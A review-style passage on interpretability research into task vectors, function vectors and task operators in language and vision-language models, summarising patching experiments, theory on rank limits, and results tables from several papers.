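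Those vectors passed the usual test by raising average accuracy across all shifts from 8% to 26%. Answering with a neighbouring month is sometimes correct when the intended shift is one or eleven months, so the average rose even though the vectors failed on the other shifts. The study covers only one model and one family of tasks, but it suggests that prompts with few distinct examples can produce a vector for a simpler task than the one the model inferred.

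A stricter test compares the model's predictions with the vector to its predictions with the examples. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn propose the average KL divergence between the two:

$$d=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{examples}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The measure doesn't require correct answers for the test queries. On four classification datasets, vectors with lower divergence gave higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6. The month vectors would probably do badly on this test, since the model gave the right shifts when it saw the examples.

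### One vector as one example

There is also a mathematical argument that one vector can't represent some tasks, however well a researcher extracts it. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang, Zhu and Ning study a simplified transformer with linear attention, which drops the step that makes attention weights add up to one. Its tasks have the form $y=Wx$, where $x$ and $y$ are vectors and $W$ is an unknown matrix. In the simplest case, a model that sees examples $(x_i,y_i)$ in effect estimates $W$ as

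$$W_{\text{examples}}\;\propto\;\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$$

If a task vector is a linear combination of the examples, as Dong and colleagues conjecture, it acts as a single example blended with weights $\beta_i$, and the estimate becomes

$$W_{\text{vector}}\;\propto\;\Big(\sum_i\beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\beta_i x_i\Big)^{\top}$$

This matrix has a rank of at most one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, so with rank one, all the outputs lie on a single line.

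Suppose the task is to swap two coordinates, and the examples are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Using both examples separately gives the right matrix, which has rank two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Blending them first, with equal weights, gives the single example (1, 1) → (1, 1), and the estimate is

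$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both inputs now produce (1, 1), so the model can no longer determine which of the two outputs is correct. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the result still has rank at most one.

Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$ only if $y=x$ or $y=-x$. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, so $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1.

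To look for this limit in a real model, they combined ordinary tasks with their reverses. A prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b", so that the model has to change the case of whichever letter it gets. These are the results for Llama-7B with ten examples:

| Task | Forwards, vector | Backwards, vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
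| English to Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

On the case task, the vector led the model to output the right letter, but in upper or lower case more or less at random. A single vector worked much better for copying and antonyms. Copying corresponds to $y=x$, and antonyms would correspond to $y=-x$ if the model represented opposites as opposite vectors.

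The pattern fits the theory, but the theory seems to rule out too much. A rank-one matrix couldn't even map 26 lower-case letters to their capitals, or copy them, because all its outputs would lie on one line. Yet a single vector works for both tasks, so in a real model the weights must supply most of the mapping while the vector selects it. Perhaps a single vector can select "capitalise" or "make lower case", but less reliably "do whichever of these applies to the query".

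Adding more vectors should help if rank is the main problem. Dong and colleagues placed a separate vector at every arrow of a few-shot prompt in Llama-13B. On the two-way tasks, with one to four examples in the prompt, accuracy was only 1.3–2.1 percentage points higher than with one vector at the last arrow.

### Scaling a head's output as well as adding to it

A fixed vector makes the same change to the hidden state for every query, whereas the effect of real examples depends on the query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, work out this dependence for a single attention head. A head's attention to a token is $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the match between query and key, divided by the sum of $e^{s}$ over all available tokens. Suppose that a head looks at four tokens, with invented numbers:

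| Token | $e^{s}$ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the new input | 3 | (2, 0) |
| Second token of the new input | 1 | (0, 4) |
| First token of the example | 4 | (1, 3) |
| Second token of the example | 2 | (0, 1) |

The sum of $e^{s}$ is 10, so the attention weights are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the head's output is

$$u=0.3\,(2,0)+0.1\,(0,4)+0.4\,(1,3)+0.2\,(0,1)=(1.0,\;1.8)$$

If the example is hidden from the head, the first two tokens share all the attention, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is then $u'=(1.5,\,1.0)$. Bringing the example back does two things. It reduces the new input's share of attention from 1 to $w=0.4$, and it adds the example's own contribution, $b=0.4\,(1,3)+0.2\,(0,1)=(0.4,\,1.4)$. So

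$$u=w\,u'+b=0.4\,(1.5,\,1.0)+(0.4,\,1.4)=(1.0,\;1.8)$$

The same identity holds for any number of tokens. It means that the examples change the head's output by

$$u-u'=b-(1-w)\,u'$$

which depends on $u'$, and therefore on the query. With the numbers above, the change is (−0.5, 0.8). Now take another query, for which $u'=(3.5,\,1.0)$, and keep the same $w$ and $b$. Scaling and adding gives (1.8, 1.8), but adding the old change of (−0.5, 0.8) would give (3.0, 1.8).

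A task operator is a stored set of these $w$ and $b$ values, which Xiong and colleagues apply to a prompt without examples. The identity is exact for one head on one prompt, but applying stored values to another prompt is an approximation. In a real model $w$ and $b$ also vary with the query, so they average the values over 32 queries. For each head in every layer, they store separate values for each fixed token of the prompt template, one average for the query tokens, and one for the answer tokens.

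They compared the operators with task vectors and function vectors, all extracted from eight examples. The last three tasks in the table are reasoning benchmarks: GSM8K has school-level arithmetic problems, MATH500 has competition mathematics, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
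|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Word forms | 0.0% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Capitalisation | 0.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reversing | 0.0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |
| MATH500 | 19.0% | 26.0% | 22.4% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
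| GPQA-Diamond | 21.2% | 22.7% | 19.7% | 33.3% | 34.9% |

The operator beats both vectors on every task, with especially large gaps on reversing and MATH500. On GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy averaged 29.5% over five random choices of examples, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The operators helped little on benchmarks where the examples also helped little. With Llama 3.1 8B, the operator raised accuracy on GSM8K from 37.9% to 75.8%, close to the 80.1% reached with examples. On MATH500, the examples added only about one point, and accuracy with the operator was two points lower than without examples.

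The eight examples probably show Qwen3-8B how to lay out a solution and present the answer, since they can hardly teach it enough mathematics to raise its MATH500 score from 19% to 61%. The operator may mostly preserve that information about format, so the higher score doesn't show that it stores much mathematical skill.

The operator also intervenes in far more places than a task vector or function vector does. In Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues restricted it to the fixed tokens of the template. Accuracy on translation, word forms and capitalisation hardly changed, but accuracy on reversing fell from 39% to 8%. On GSM8K, the restricted operator scored 79.6%, slightly below the ordinary task vector's 81.1%. Reversing depended mostly on the query's tokens and removing duplicates mostly on the answer's, which is consistent with what Li and colleagues found at the commas. Much of the operator's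 advantage on these harder tasks therefore comes from covering more tokens, and not from scaling alone.

With only the template tokens, removing either $w$ or $b$ reduced scores on all the word and sequence tasks to zero. Adding can work without scaling, since a function vector only adds and scored 94.5% on capitalisation in the same model. But adding something in every head and layer without scaling evidently disrupts the model. On GSM8K, scaling alone did as well as scaling and adding together.

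Using more examples can make an operator worse. As examples take up more of the attention, $w$ approaches zero and the head's own response to the query nearly disappears. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on reversal and duplicate removal rose and then fell as examples were added. Xiong and colleagues avoided the decline by extracting operators from batches of eight examples and averaging the operators.

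### Better vectors and larger subspaces

Kwon and colleagues let the vector depend on the query in a simpler way. Their vector is $v=Mh$, where $h$ is the final hidden state without examples and $M$ is a matrix. They fit $M$ to 256 unlabelled queries so that $v$ predicts how the examples would change $h$. On eight classification datasets, Llama 2 13B averaged 59.2% without examples, 69.4% with an ordinary task vector, 79.5% with the query-dependent one and 83.0% with 30 examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, the query-dependent vector scored seven points lower than the examples did. The vector is applied after the last layer, where it can affect only the prediction of the next token, so it is unlikely to help much with counting or intermediate steps.

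Some of the earlier failures may be due to poor vectors rather than to a limit on what vectors can do. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, used gradient descent to learn a weight for each attention head, and added a separate vector in each layer. In GPT-J, with no examples in the prompt, this method scored 54% on English-to-French translation, compared with 23% for an ordinary function vector, and 54% on antonyms, compared with 35%. But it scored only 16% at naming an athlete's sport.

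Saglam and colleagues also tested small transformers on regression prompts longer than any they were trained on. Function vectors helped somewhat with linear functions, and the learned vectors worked much better. But the examples were still in the prompt, and the learned vectors had been fitted to these longer prompts, so the learned vectors may have helped the model handle unfamiliar positions instead of giving it information about the task.

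Another possibility is that a family of tasks needs a subspace of several directions rather than a line. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for one in Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations such as country to capital. Shuffling the answers in the examples reduced accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%. They copied part of the hidden state at layer 30 from the run with correct examples into the run with shuffled ones. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions raised accuracy to 60.5%, which recovered 78.8% of the loss, while copying all the other dimensions recovered nothing.

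The 73 dimensions serve all 34 relations, so the result doesn't show how many a single task needs. The dimensions may also represent the answer rather than the task. Both runs had the same query, and layer 30 is near the end of the model, where the hidden state may already contain the answer. Tang and colleagues also chose the dimensions for their relationship to the target outputs. Random sets of the same size had almost no effect when they tried to switch the model to another relation, but that doesn't show whether the chosen dimensions represent the task or the answer. Repeating the experiment with a dummy query, like the one Hendel and colleagues used, would help to separate the two.

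## Locating task information in the attention heads of visual models

Researchers know roughly where to look for a task vector in a text prompt, because the model has to answer right after the last separator. An image has no separator, and some models process all its parts at once, so researchers have to search positions in the image as well as attention heads. The search is easier in vision-language models, because their prompts end in text.

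A good score after patching is not enough to show that task information is located in certain heads. Random heads might have scored nearly as well, and a result from one model may be an accident of how that model was trained.

### A model that only fills in images

The first attempt used MAE-VQGAN, an earlier model by some of the same researchers that handles images but not text. Its prompt is a two-by-two grid. The top row is an example, such as a photo of a dog next to a mask marking the dog's outline. The bottom row has a new photo and a blank square, which the model fills in.

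Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, started by scoring the output of each head at each position:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance across all tasks}}{\text{average variance within one task}}$$

The score is high if a head's output changes with the task but not much with the picture. Outputs of the top-scoring heads clustered by task. But Hojel and colleagues acknowledge that a head that merely responds to colour would also score well, because segmentation masks are black and white while the other tasks' output images are in colour. Patching the top-scoring positions also failed. On segmentation, the overlap with the correct mask was 0.15, no better than when patching random positions.

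They then searched for positions that worked in combination. For each head, the search could patch in the task's average activation across the whole query square, across the whole blank square, or at a single summary token. It tried many random combinations on ten training images and gradually favoured the choices that reduced the error. The patched model got the new photo but no example:

| Task | One example, no patching | Searched positions | Random positions |
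|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (overlap, higher is better) | 0.338 | 0.353 | 0.170 |
| Brightening a dark photo (error) | 0.685 | 0.458 | 3.000 |
| Colouring (error) | 0.618 | 0.453 | 3.025 |
| Filling in a missing region (error) | 0.550 | 0.480 | 2.350 |

This is causal evidence, and the searched positions easily beat random ones, but the random control is weak. Errors that large suggest that random patching broke the model, which would happen wherever the task information was. Hojel and colleagues also ran a simpler search that provides a better control, once in the highest-scoring layers and once in random layers. The random layers did clearly worse on three tasks but almost as well on colouring, with an error of 0.568 against 0.555, so the location hardly seems to matter for that task.

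Patching the model at the positions found by the search also works better than leaving it unpatched, but the comparison is unfair because the search used ten solved images and the unpatched model had only one.

Hojel and colleagues also could not narrow the task information down to whole heads. When they patched each chosen head at every position, the overlap on segmentation fell to about 0.25. The overlap was 0.09–0.14 when they patched only the encoder, which reads the image, and 0.29–0.34 when they patched only the decoder, which produces the new image. They conclude that the task information is spread through the network, though they tested only one visual model.

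### Compressing hundreds of examples

Images take up many tokens in a prompt. Qwen-VL, an early vision-language model from Alibaba, uses 256 tokens for each image and has room for 8,192 in total. In *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) wanted to give such models more examples than would fit. They ran the model 100 times, each time with four different image-text examples, and averaged each head's output at the last token across these runs. They then used a search like the one above, with another 100 examples, to choose the heads whose usual output they would replace with the average. Unlike a function vector, which sums the outputs of several heads, this method keeps each average in its own head.

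They tested four models on VizWiz, a set of photos that blind people took, with their questions about them:

| Model | No examples | Eight examples | Patched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 35.2% | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| Idefics2 | 31.3% | 43.8% | 52.5% |
| VILA-1.5 | 28.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% |
| Mantis | 36.3% | 27.5% | 51.0% |

On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, the improvements over eight examples were much smaller, between 0.5 and 4.1 points. One reason might be that "unanswerable" is an accepted answer on VizWiz, so a model can gain a lot by learning when to give it.

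Accuracy mostly rose with the number of examples behind the averages, up to a point. These are the VizWiz results for Qwen-VL:

| Examples per run | 100 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| 8 | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| 25 | 56.4% | 51.4% |

The model scored 49.8% with 25 ordinary examples in the prompt, better than with 400 compressed examples and about the same as with 800. On a flower-recognition task, accuracy stopped improving after 100 examples.

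In one test on VILA-1.5, Huang and colleagues used the activations from a single run with four examples instead of averages from 100 runs. The model scored 57.4% on VizWiz, slightly more than with the averages and far more than the 39.3% it scored with four examples in the prompt. Averaging may therefore not be what helps most. If the heads still came from a search over 100 solved questions, that search probably accounts for much of the gain.

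The evidence is causal and covers four models, but Huang and colleagues don't compare their heads with random ones. Heads chosen for VizWiz also worked on OK-VQA, where VILA-1.5 scored 38.3% with them and 40.6% with heads chosen for OK-VQA. Without a comparison to random heads, it's hard to tell whether the two tasks share heads or the choice of heads matters little. Later work on visual relations cites the method as a precedent but goes back to scoring heads one at a time.

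### Heads for visual relations

That later work, *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), applies the method of Todd and colleagues to OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each example has a picture, the name of one object in it and the name of a second object related to the first. If the relation is "above", the answer for "cup" is whatever is above the cup. The prompt never names the relation, so the model has to infer it from four examples.

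Some of the pictures are synthetic. They have a reference object near the middle, one object on each of its four sides, and a sixth object further away. The others are real photographs from a dataset called GQA, with seven spatial relations, such as "behind", and five that Fu and colleagues call agentic, such as "riding". The models found all this difficult:

| Model | Synthetic: none / four examples | GQA spatial: none / four | GQA agentic: none / four |
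|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 4.8% / 9.7% | 11.8% / 19.0% | 21.8% / 41.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% / 26.8% | 21.6% / 31.6% | 39.9% / 57.7% |

In a synthetic picture, guessing among the five other objects would be right 20% of the time, and guessing among the four neighbours would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL's accuracy of 26.8% therefore suggests that it hardly inferred the relation.

Fu and colleagues ranked the heads by causal indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had, but measured it on prompts whose four examples each showed a different relation, rather than on prompts with shuffled answers. Few heads had a large effect, and most of those were in the middle layers. Fu and colleagues built the function vector for each relation from the ten highest-ranked heads for that relation, out of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL, whereas Todd and colleagues used the same heads for every task. Accuracy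 was highest with about 6 to 12 heads and fell with more.

Injecting the vector into prompts without examples improved accuracy, but only slightly on synthetic pictures. In a test with ten previously unseen objects, Qwen3-VL scored 23.3% with the vector and 21.3% with four examples. OpenFlamingo scored 11% and 9.4%. Much better scores would be surprising, since the vectors are averages over prompts that the models mostly get wrong. Todd and colleagues had averaged only over prompts that the model answered correctly.

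Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the vector, using gradient descent on 1,000 solved pictures while keeping the model's weights fixed. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the new objects rose to 72.2%, though OpenFlamingo's reached only 13.6%. Qwen3-VL can evidently detect which object is above another, and adding one vector at one position is enough to make it answer accordingly. It seems to lack a way to get that vector from four examples. But this result is little evidence about the ten heads, because gradient descent might have found an equally good vector from a random start, which Fu and colleagues don't report trying.

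The two models also differ in how similar their vectors are to one another. In OpenFlamingo, any two of the vectors for above, below, left and right have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In Qwen3-VL, the vectors for above and below have a similarity of 0.01. The OpenFlamingo vectors must consist largely of something that all four relations share, perhaps just "name another object in the picture". That would also explain why vectors from synthetic pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors from photographs did. Fu and colleagues ran that test only on OpenFlamingo.

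They also combined the four vectors to handle diagonal relations, such as "above right", for which they had extracted no vector. A single solved picture sets the weights. If $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the two objects in that picture, the weight of the vector $v_t$ is

$$w_t=\frac{P(y_1\mid x_1,v_t)}{\sum_{t'}P(y_1\mid x_1,v_{t'})}$$

Suppose that a key is above and to the right of a cup, and that the probability of "key" is 0.30 with the "above" vector, 0.20 with the "right" vector and 0.05 with each of the other two. Dividing each probability by their total gives weights of 0.50, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.08, and the weighted sum of the vectors goes into a prompt with a new picture. Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% this way, compared with 28.7% from four examples, and OpenFlamingo scored 16.8%, compared with 8.1%.

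The model may not have needed the combined vector. If each test picture has one object in each diagonal position, "above" alone rules out two of the four objects, and guessing between the other two would be right half the time. Fu and colleagues compare the combined vector with ordinary prompts, but not with the best single vector.

The ranking of heads is causal, but there is no comparison between vectors built from the top heads and from random ones. The decline beyond 12 heads partly makes up for this, since it shows that lower-ranked heads add nothing useful. The method runs on both models, but its clearest success, in Qwen3-VL, comes from a vector that training had changed.

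### Fetching an image

An attention head can be important for answering a question about images without representing the task. For example, a prompt might contain ten photos and the question "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" The model has to find the photo with the sofa and then look for a bottle. Asking how many bottles are in that photo changes the task but not the relevant photo, while replacing "sofa" with "bicycle" in the original question changes the relevant photo but not the task. A head that represents the task should respond to the first change, and a head that locates the relevant photo should respond to the second.

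Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads of the second kind in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*. They gave four vision-language models prompts with five or six photos mixed into unrelated text, and a question about the one photo that contained, for example, a zebra. They then measured how strongly each head attended to each photo from the last mention of "zebra". In all four models, the best head was number 10 in layer 21, which attended most to the right photo 87–92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. On a separate benchmark with ten photos per prompt, the same head picked the right photo 79–84% of the time, compared with 57% for CLIP, a standard model for matching images with text.

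Attention shows where a head reads from, but later layers receive only its output. So Park and colleagues also trained a small classifier on each head's output to identify the right photo among 1,200. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads by attention were also in the top 100 by this test, compared with about nine if the rankings were unrelated.

To see which heads the models use, they set the outputs of selected heads to zero while the model read the part of the question that identifies the photo. Heads on both lists mattered most, on average over the four models. In a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, accuracy on yes-or-no questions with three photos was 74.1% before any ablation. These are the losses beyond those from ablating equally many random heads:

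| Heads ablated | On both lists | Attention list only | Output list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.4 points | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| 30 | 21.0 points | 13.6 points | 1.7 points |

This is a much stronger case than the ones for task vectors because it is causal, has a proper random control, and holds in five models, with some variation. In InternVL3.5-8B, removing many of the heads that were only on the attention list sometimes did as much damage as removing those on both lists. The models are not fully independent, though, because all five contain language models from the Qwen family, and two pairs share the same one. This probably explains some of the agreement about particular heads.

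Park and colleagues located heads that retrieve information from the photo. Because the form of the question stays the same throughout, their method can't pick out heads that distinguish one task from another. A function vector is an average over prompts with different photos, which should remove most of what a photo-retrieving head contributes.

### Moving a count from image to text

Counting raises a similar problem. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) made pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of black dots, such as three and five. They patched hidden states from one picture's run into the other's to see when the model's answer would switch. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching the image tokens worked up to about layer 15, then its effect dropped sharply. After that, patching the last token of the prompt had the larger effect, which peaked at layer 23. The count evidently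 moves from the image to the text between those layers.

Che and colleagues then patched heads one at a time. Of 784 heads, 43 had an effect above their chosen threshold. Some of these attend mostly to the image, such as one in layer 18 that puts 94% of its attention there. Others, mainly in later layers, seem to collect a count that is already in the text positions. The most influential head, in layer 26, puts only 3% of its attention on the image. When the researchers translated its output into words, using a method similar to the logit lens, the top word was the correct number 55% of the time.

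Both pictures in a pair come with the same question, so the patched heads carry the number of dots but don't have to carry the instruction to count. More than a third of the 20 most important heads for counting were also among the most important for tasks that need more reasoning, such as mathematics problems with diagrams, but naming colours relied on mostly different heads.

The causal evidence for individual heads is good, since the same test covered all 784 and most had little effect. But Che and colleagues didn't remove the 43 heads together and compare the effect with that of removing 43 random heads. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, influence also shifts from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens lose their influence but the last prompt token never gains it, and the model counts dots correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL.

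Che and colleagues also used their findings to train Qwen2.5-VL on simple pictures of dots and polygons. Its accuracy at counting realistic objects rose from 73.5% to 84.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusted attention in every layer, accounted for 6.3 points of the gain. Training selected layers to attend to the objects added 2.6 points, and sharpening the attention of the counting heads added the last 2.5. They did not sharpen random heads for comparison, so it is unclear whether that last gain depended on choosing the right ones.

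## Task vectors shared between text and images

The studies of visual attention heads took vectors from prompts with images and used them on other images. Luo and colleagues tested whether a vector taken from text examples would also work on an image. They patched whole hidden states and did not trace them to particular heads. The transfer worked in all three vision-language models they tried, and on average patching in the single vector gave better results than prompting with the text examples it came from.

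### From text examples to a picture

The six tasks are to name a country's capital, a country's currency, an animal's Latin name, the word for an animal's young, the typical colour of a fruit or vegetable, and its typical flavour. Each task can be given as text examples, image examples or an instruction. For the capital task, a text example pairs "Greece" with "Athens", an image example pairs the Greek flag with "Athens", and the instruction is "The capital city of the country:". The pictures come from Wikipedia. Each task has 30 items for choosing the best layer and 100 for testing.

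The procedure is the two-pass experiment of Hendel and colleagues, with a picture as the query:

$$h_{l,\text{txt}}^{t}=f(p_{\text{txt}}^{t}),\qquad y_{\text{img}}=f_{\text{patch}}\big(x_{\text{img}}\mid h_{l,\text{txt}}^{t}\big)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state of the model $f$ after layer $l$, at the last colon of a prompt $p$ with five text examples of task $t$. In the second pass, $h$ replaces the hidden state at the colon after the picture $x$, and nothing else in that prompt indicates the task.

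*Task Vectors are Cross-Modal* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, shows one query in full. The text examples pair Peru with Lima, Australia with Canberra, Micronesia with Palikir, Cameroon with Yaoundé and South Korea with Seoul. The query is a picture that stands for France. Without any examples, Idefics2 answers "France", so it recognises the picture, but nothing in the prompt indicates that it should name a capital. With the five examples before the picture, it still answers "France", then adds another question and answers that with "Italy". With the vector from those examples instead, it answers "Paris".

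These are the average accuracies over the six tasks. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%.

| Model | No examples | Image examples, prompted | Image examples, patched | Text examples, prompted | Text examples, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0% | – | – | 18% | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 18% | 20% | 9% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 43% | 31% | 18% | 51% |

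LLaVA-v1.5 has no scores for image examples because it can't learn from them in context, but a task vector from text examples still helps it do the task on an image.

Patching also works from image examples to text queries, though less well than from text examples. The four combinations make it possible to estimate what it costs to switch from one kind of input to the other:

| Model | Text to text | Image to image | Text to image | Image to text |
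|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-Fuyu | 34% | 20% | 31% | 25% |
| Idefics2 | 65% | 31% | 51% | 42% |

Idefics2 averages 48% accuracy when the examples and the query are both text or both images, and 46.5% when one is text and the other is images. For Mantis-Fuyu, the averages are 27% and 28%. Images make weaker examples and harder queries than text, but switching between the two seems to lower accuracy very little. This is probably the paper's best evidence for a shared representation, although it holds only on average. On the capital cities task, for example, Idefics2 averages 77.5% without a switch and 71% with one.

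### Why one vector can beat the whole prompt

The vector comes from the prompt, so it can't contain more information about the task than the prompt does. Its advantage must come from how the model uses that information. When the text examples and the picture are in one prompt, the model forms a task vector at the colons in the examples before it reaches the picture. At the final colon, it has to apply the task to the picture, and apparently it doesn't. Its answers are much like those it gives without examples, which mostly name or describe what is in the picture.

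Patching skips the step that fails by putting the task information directly at the final colon. It also erases whatever the model had computed there, which may include information that would lead it to output "France".

Luo and colleagues suggested in the earlier version that prompts combining text examples with a picture query are unusual in the training data, while a task vector by itself is more familiar to the model. They did not test this, but some of their other results are consistent with it. Patching Idefics2 with a vector from image examples gives lower accuracy than putting the same examples in the prompt, and the same is usually true of text examples with text queries. Patching seems to outperform prompting only when the prompt mixes text and images. It also did so with the question-and-answer format that Idefics2's developers recommend, where the patched vector scored 54% and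 the prompted text examples 15%, so the choice of format does not explain the result.

In a mixed prompt, the task information may never reach the final colon, or it may reach it but be overridden by the model's tendency to describe the picture. The logit lens could help distinguish these cases, but Luo and colleagues applied it only to prompts whose inputs were all text or all images.

Mixed prompts sometimes work. Luo and colleagues built three more tasks from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs. They chose questions that people had asked about many photos, such as "What color is the man's shirt?", and removed the question so that Idefics2 had to infer it from the answers. In the text examples, a detailed description written by another model replaced the photo.

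| Task | Image examples, prompted | Image examples, patched | Text examples, prompted | Text examples, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of food | 70% | 49% | 85% | 93% |
| Colour of the man's shirt | 41% | 19% | 48% | 56% |
| What the man is holding | 46% | 39% | 56% | 59% |
| Average | 52% | 36% | 63% | 69% |

Here prompting nearly matches patching. This may be because a long description followed by a photo is a more familiar sequence than a list of country names followed by a flag, or because the tasks are closer to describing a picture, which the model tends to do anyway. The gap of 33 points on the original six tasks therefore does not hold for mixed prompts in general.

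Patching also takes less time and memory when the examples are long. With 30 of these descriptions in the prompt, one run took 2.2 seconds and 20 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.2 seconds and 8 gigabytes with the vector. Getting the vector still requires running the long prompt once. In a test of conflicting tasks, patching in a vector from a new instruction made the model attempt the new task in 36–65% of cases, depending on the kind of task, compared with 6–49% when the instruction was in the system prompt.

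### Vectors from the base language model and from instructions

LLaVA-v1.5 was built from Vicuna, and Idefics2 from Mistral, both language models that process only text. Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to each language model and the model built from it, and compared the resulting task vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for Vicuna and LLaVA-v1.5, and 0.89 for Mistral and Idefics2. Vectors for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.58. That baseline is high probably because hidden states at the same kind of colon have a lot in common whatever the task.

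They then patched vectors from the language models into the vision-language models, using pictures as queries. Vicuna's vectors gave LLaVA-v1.5 an average accuracy of 37%, compared with 32% for its own vectors. Mistral's gave Idefics2 52%, compared with 51% for its own. So a vector from a model that has never processed an image can make a vision-language model built from it name the capital of a country shown in a picture. Some tasks showed larger differences, in both directions. In Idefics2, replacing the model's own vector with Mistral's raised accuracy on currencies from 40% to 58% but lowered it on the names of young animals from 62% to 55%.

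Other kinds of vector also still work after a model is trained to handle images. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took steering vectors from text-only base models and applied them to multimodal models built from those base models. The best method raised accuracy by up to 7.3% on questions about spatial relations and up to 3.3% on counting.

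Luo and colleagues also extracted vectors from instructions without examples. These vectors worked about as well on images as vectors from five text examples when scoring ignored capitalization, which an instruction doesn't specify. Averaging the two kinds of vector improved accuracy by 18% over the examples alone and made it vary less with the choice of examples. They suggest that an instruction defines the task without the bias of a particular set of examples, while the examples clarify the form of the answer. This result doesn't establish whether the two kinds of vector are the same representation, and later work disputes that they are.

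The instruction vectors still work when the instructions contain some misspellings. In one test, their average accuracy was 39% with the original instructions, 37% after one swap of neighbouring letters and 35% after two.

### From the colon to the answer

Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last colon of the prompt after each of Idefics2's 32 layers to see how an answer develops. They did this for 100 sets of text examples and 100 sets of image examples. On capital cities, the early layers mostly give "auf", which the logit lens produces for any colon in this model. The middle layers give words related to the task, such as "headquarters", and the last layers give city names. The sequence is the same for text and image examples.

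Luo and colleagues put the first phase at roughly the first half of the layers, the second at the next 40% and the third at the last 10%. These boundaries come from comparing the probabilities of only three words: "auf", "capital" and the right answer. The three probabilities were rescaled to add up to one, so one word can appear to dominate a layer even if the model gives all three a tiny probability. The most probable words in the whole vocabulary are better evidence for the sequence of phases, as are the patching results, which are best in the middle layers of Idefics2 and LLaVA-v1.5. In Mantis-Fuyu, patching works best somewhat later.

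These are some of the highest-ranked words for the task vectors:

| Task | Text examples | Image examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | headquarters, cities, city | headquarters, administr, cities | city, GU, vik |
| Currency | currency, dollar, dollars | currency, undefined, dollars | itos, otherwise only symbols |
| Latin name | species, genus, habitat | species, genus, mamm | species, genus, animals |
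| Young animal | pup, babies, baby | young, species, animal | baby, babies, called |
| Colour | yellow, pink, green | green, yes, yellow | colors, color, colour |
| Flavour | flavor, taste, mild | yes, none, anger | taste, tastes, arom |

The vectors from text and image examples have the same top word for the first three tasks. This agreement is informative because the model did not have to represent image examples with directions that correspond to English words. But a vector whose top word fits the task may still not help the model perform it. The vector from image examples of young animals has "young" as its top word, yet it gave only 3% accuracy on image queries and 4% on text queries.

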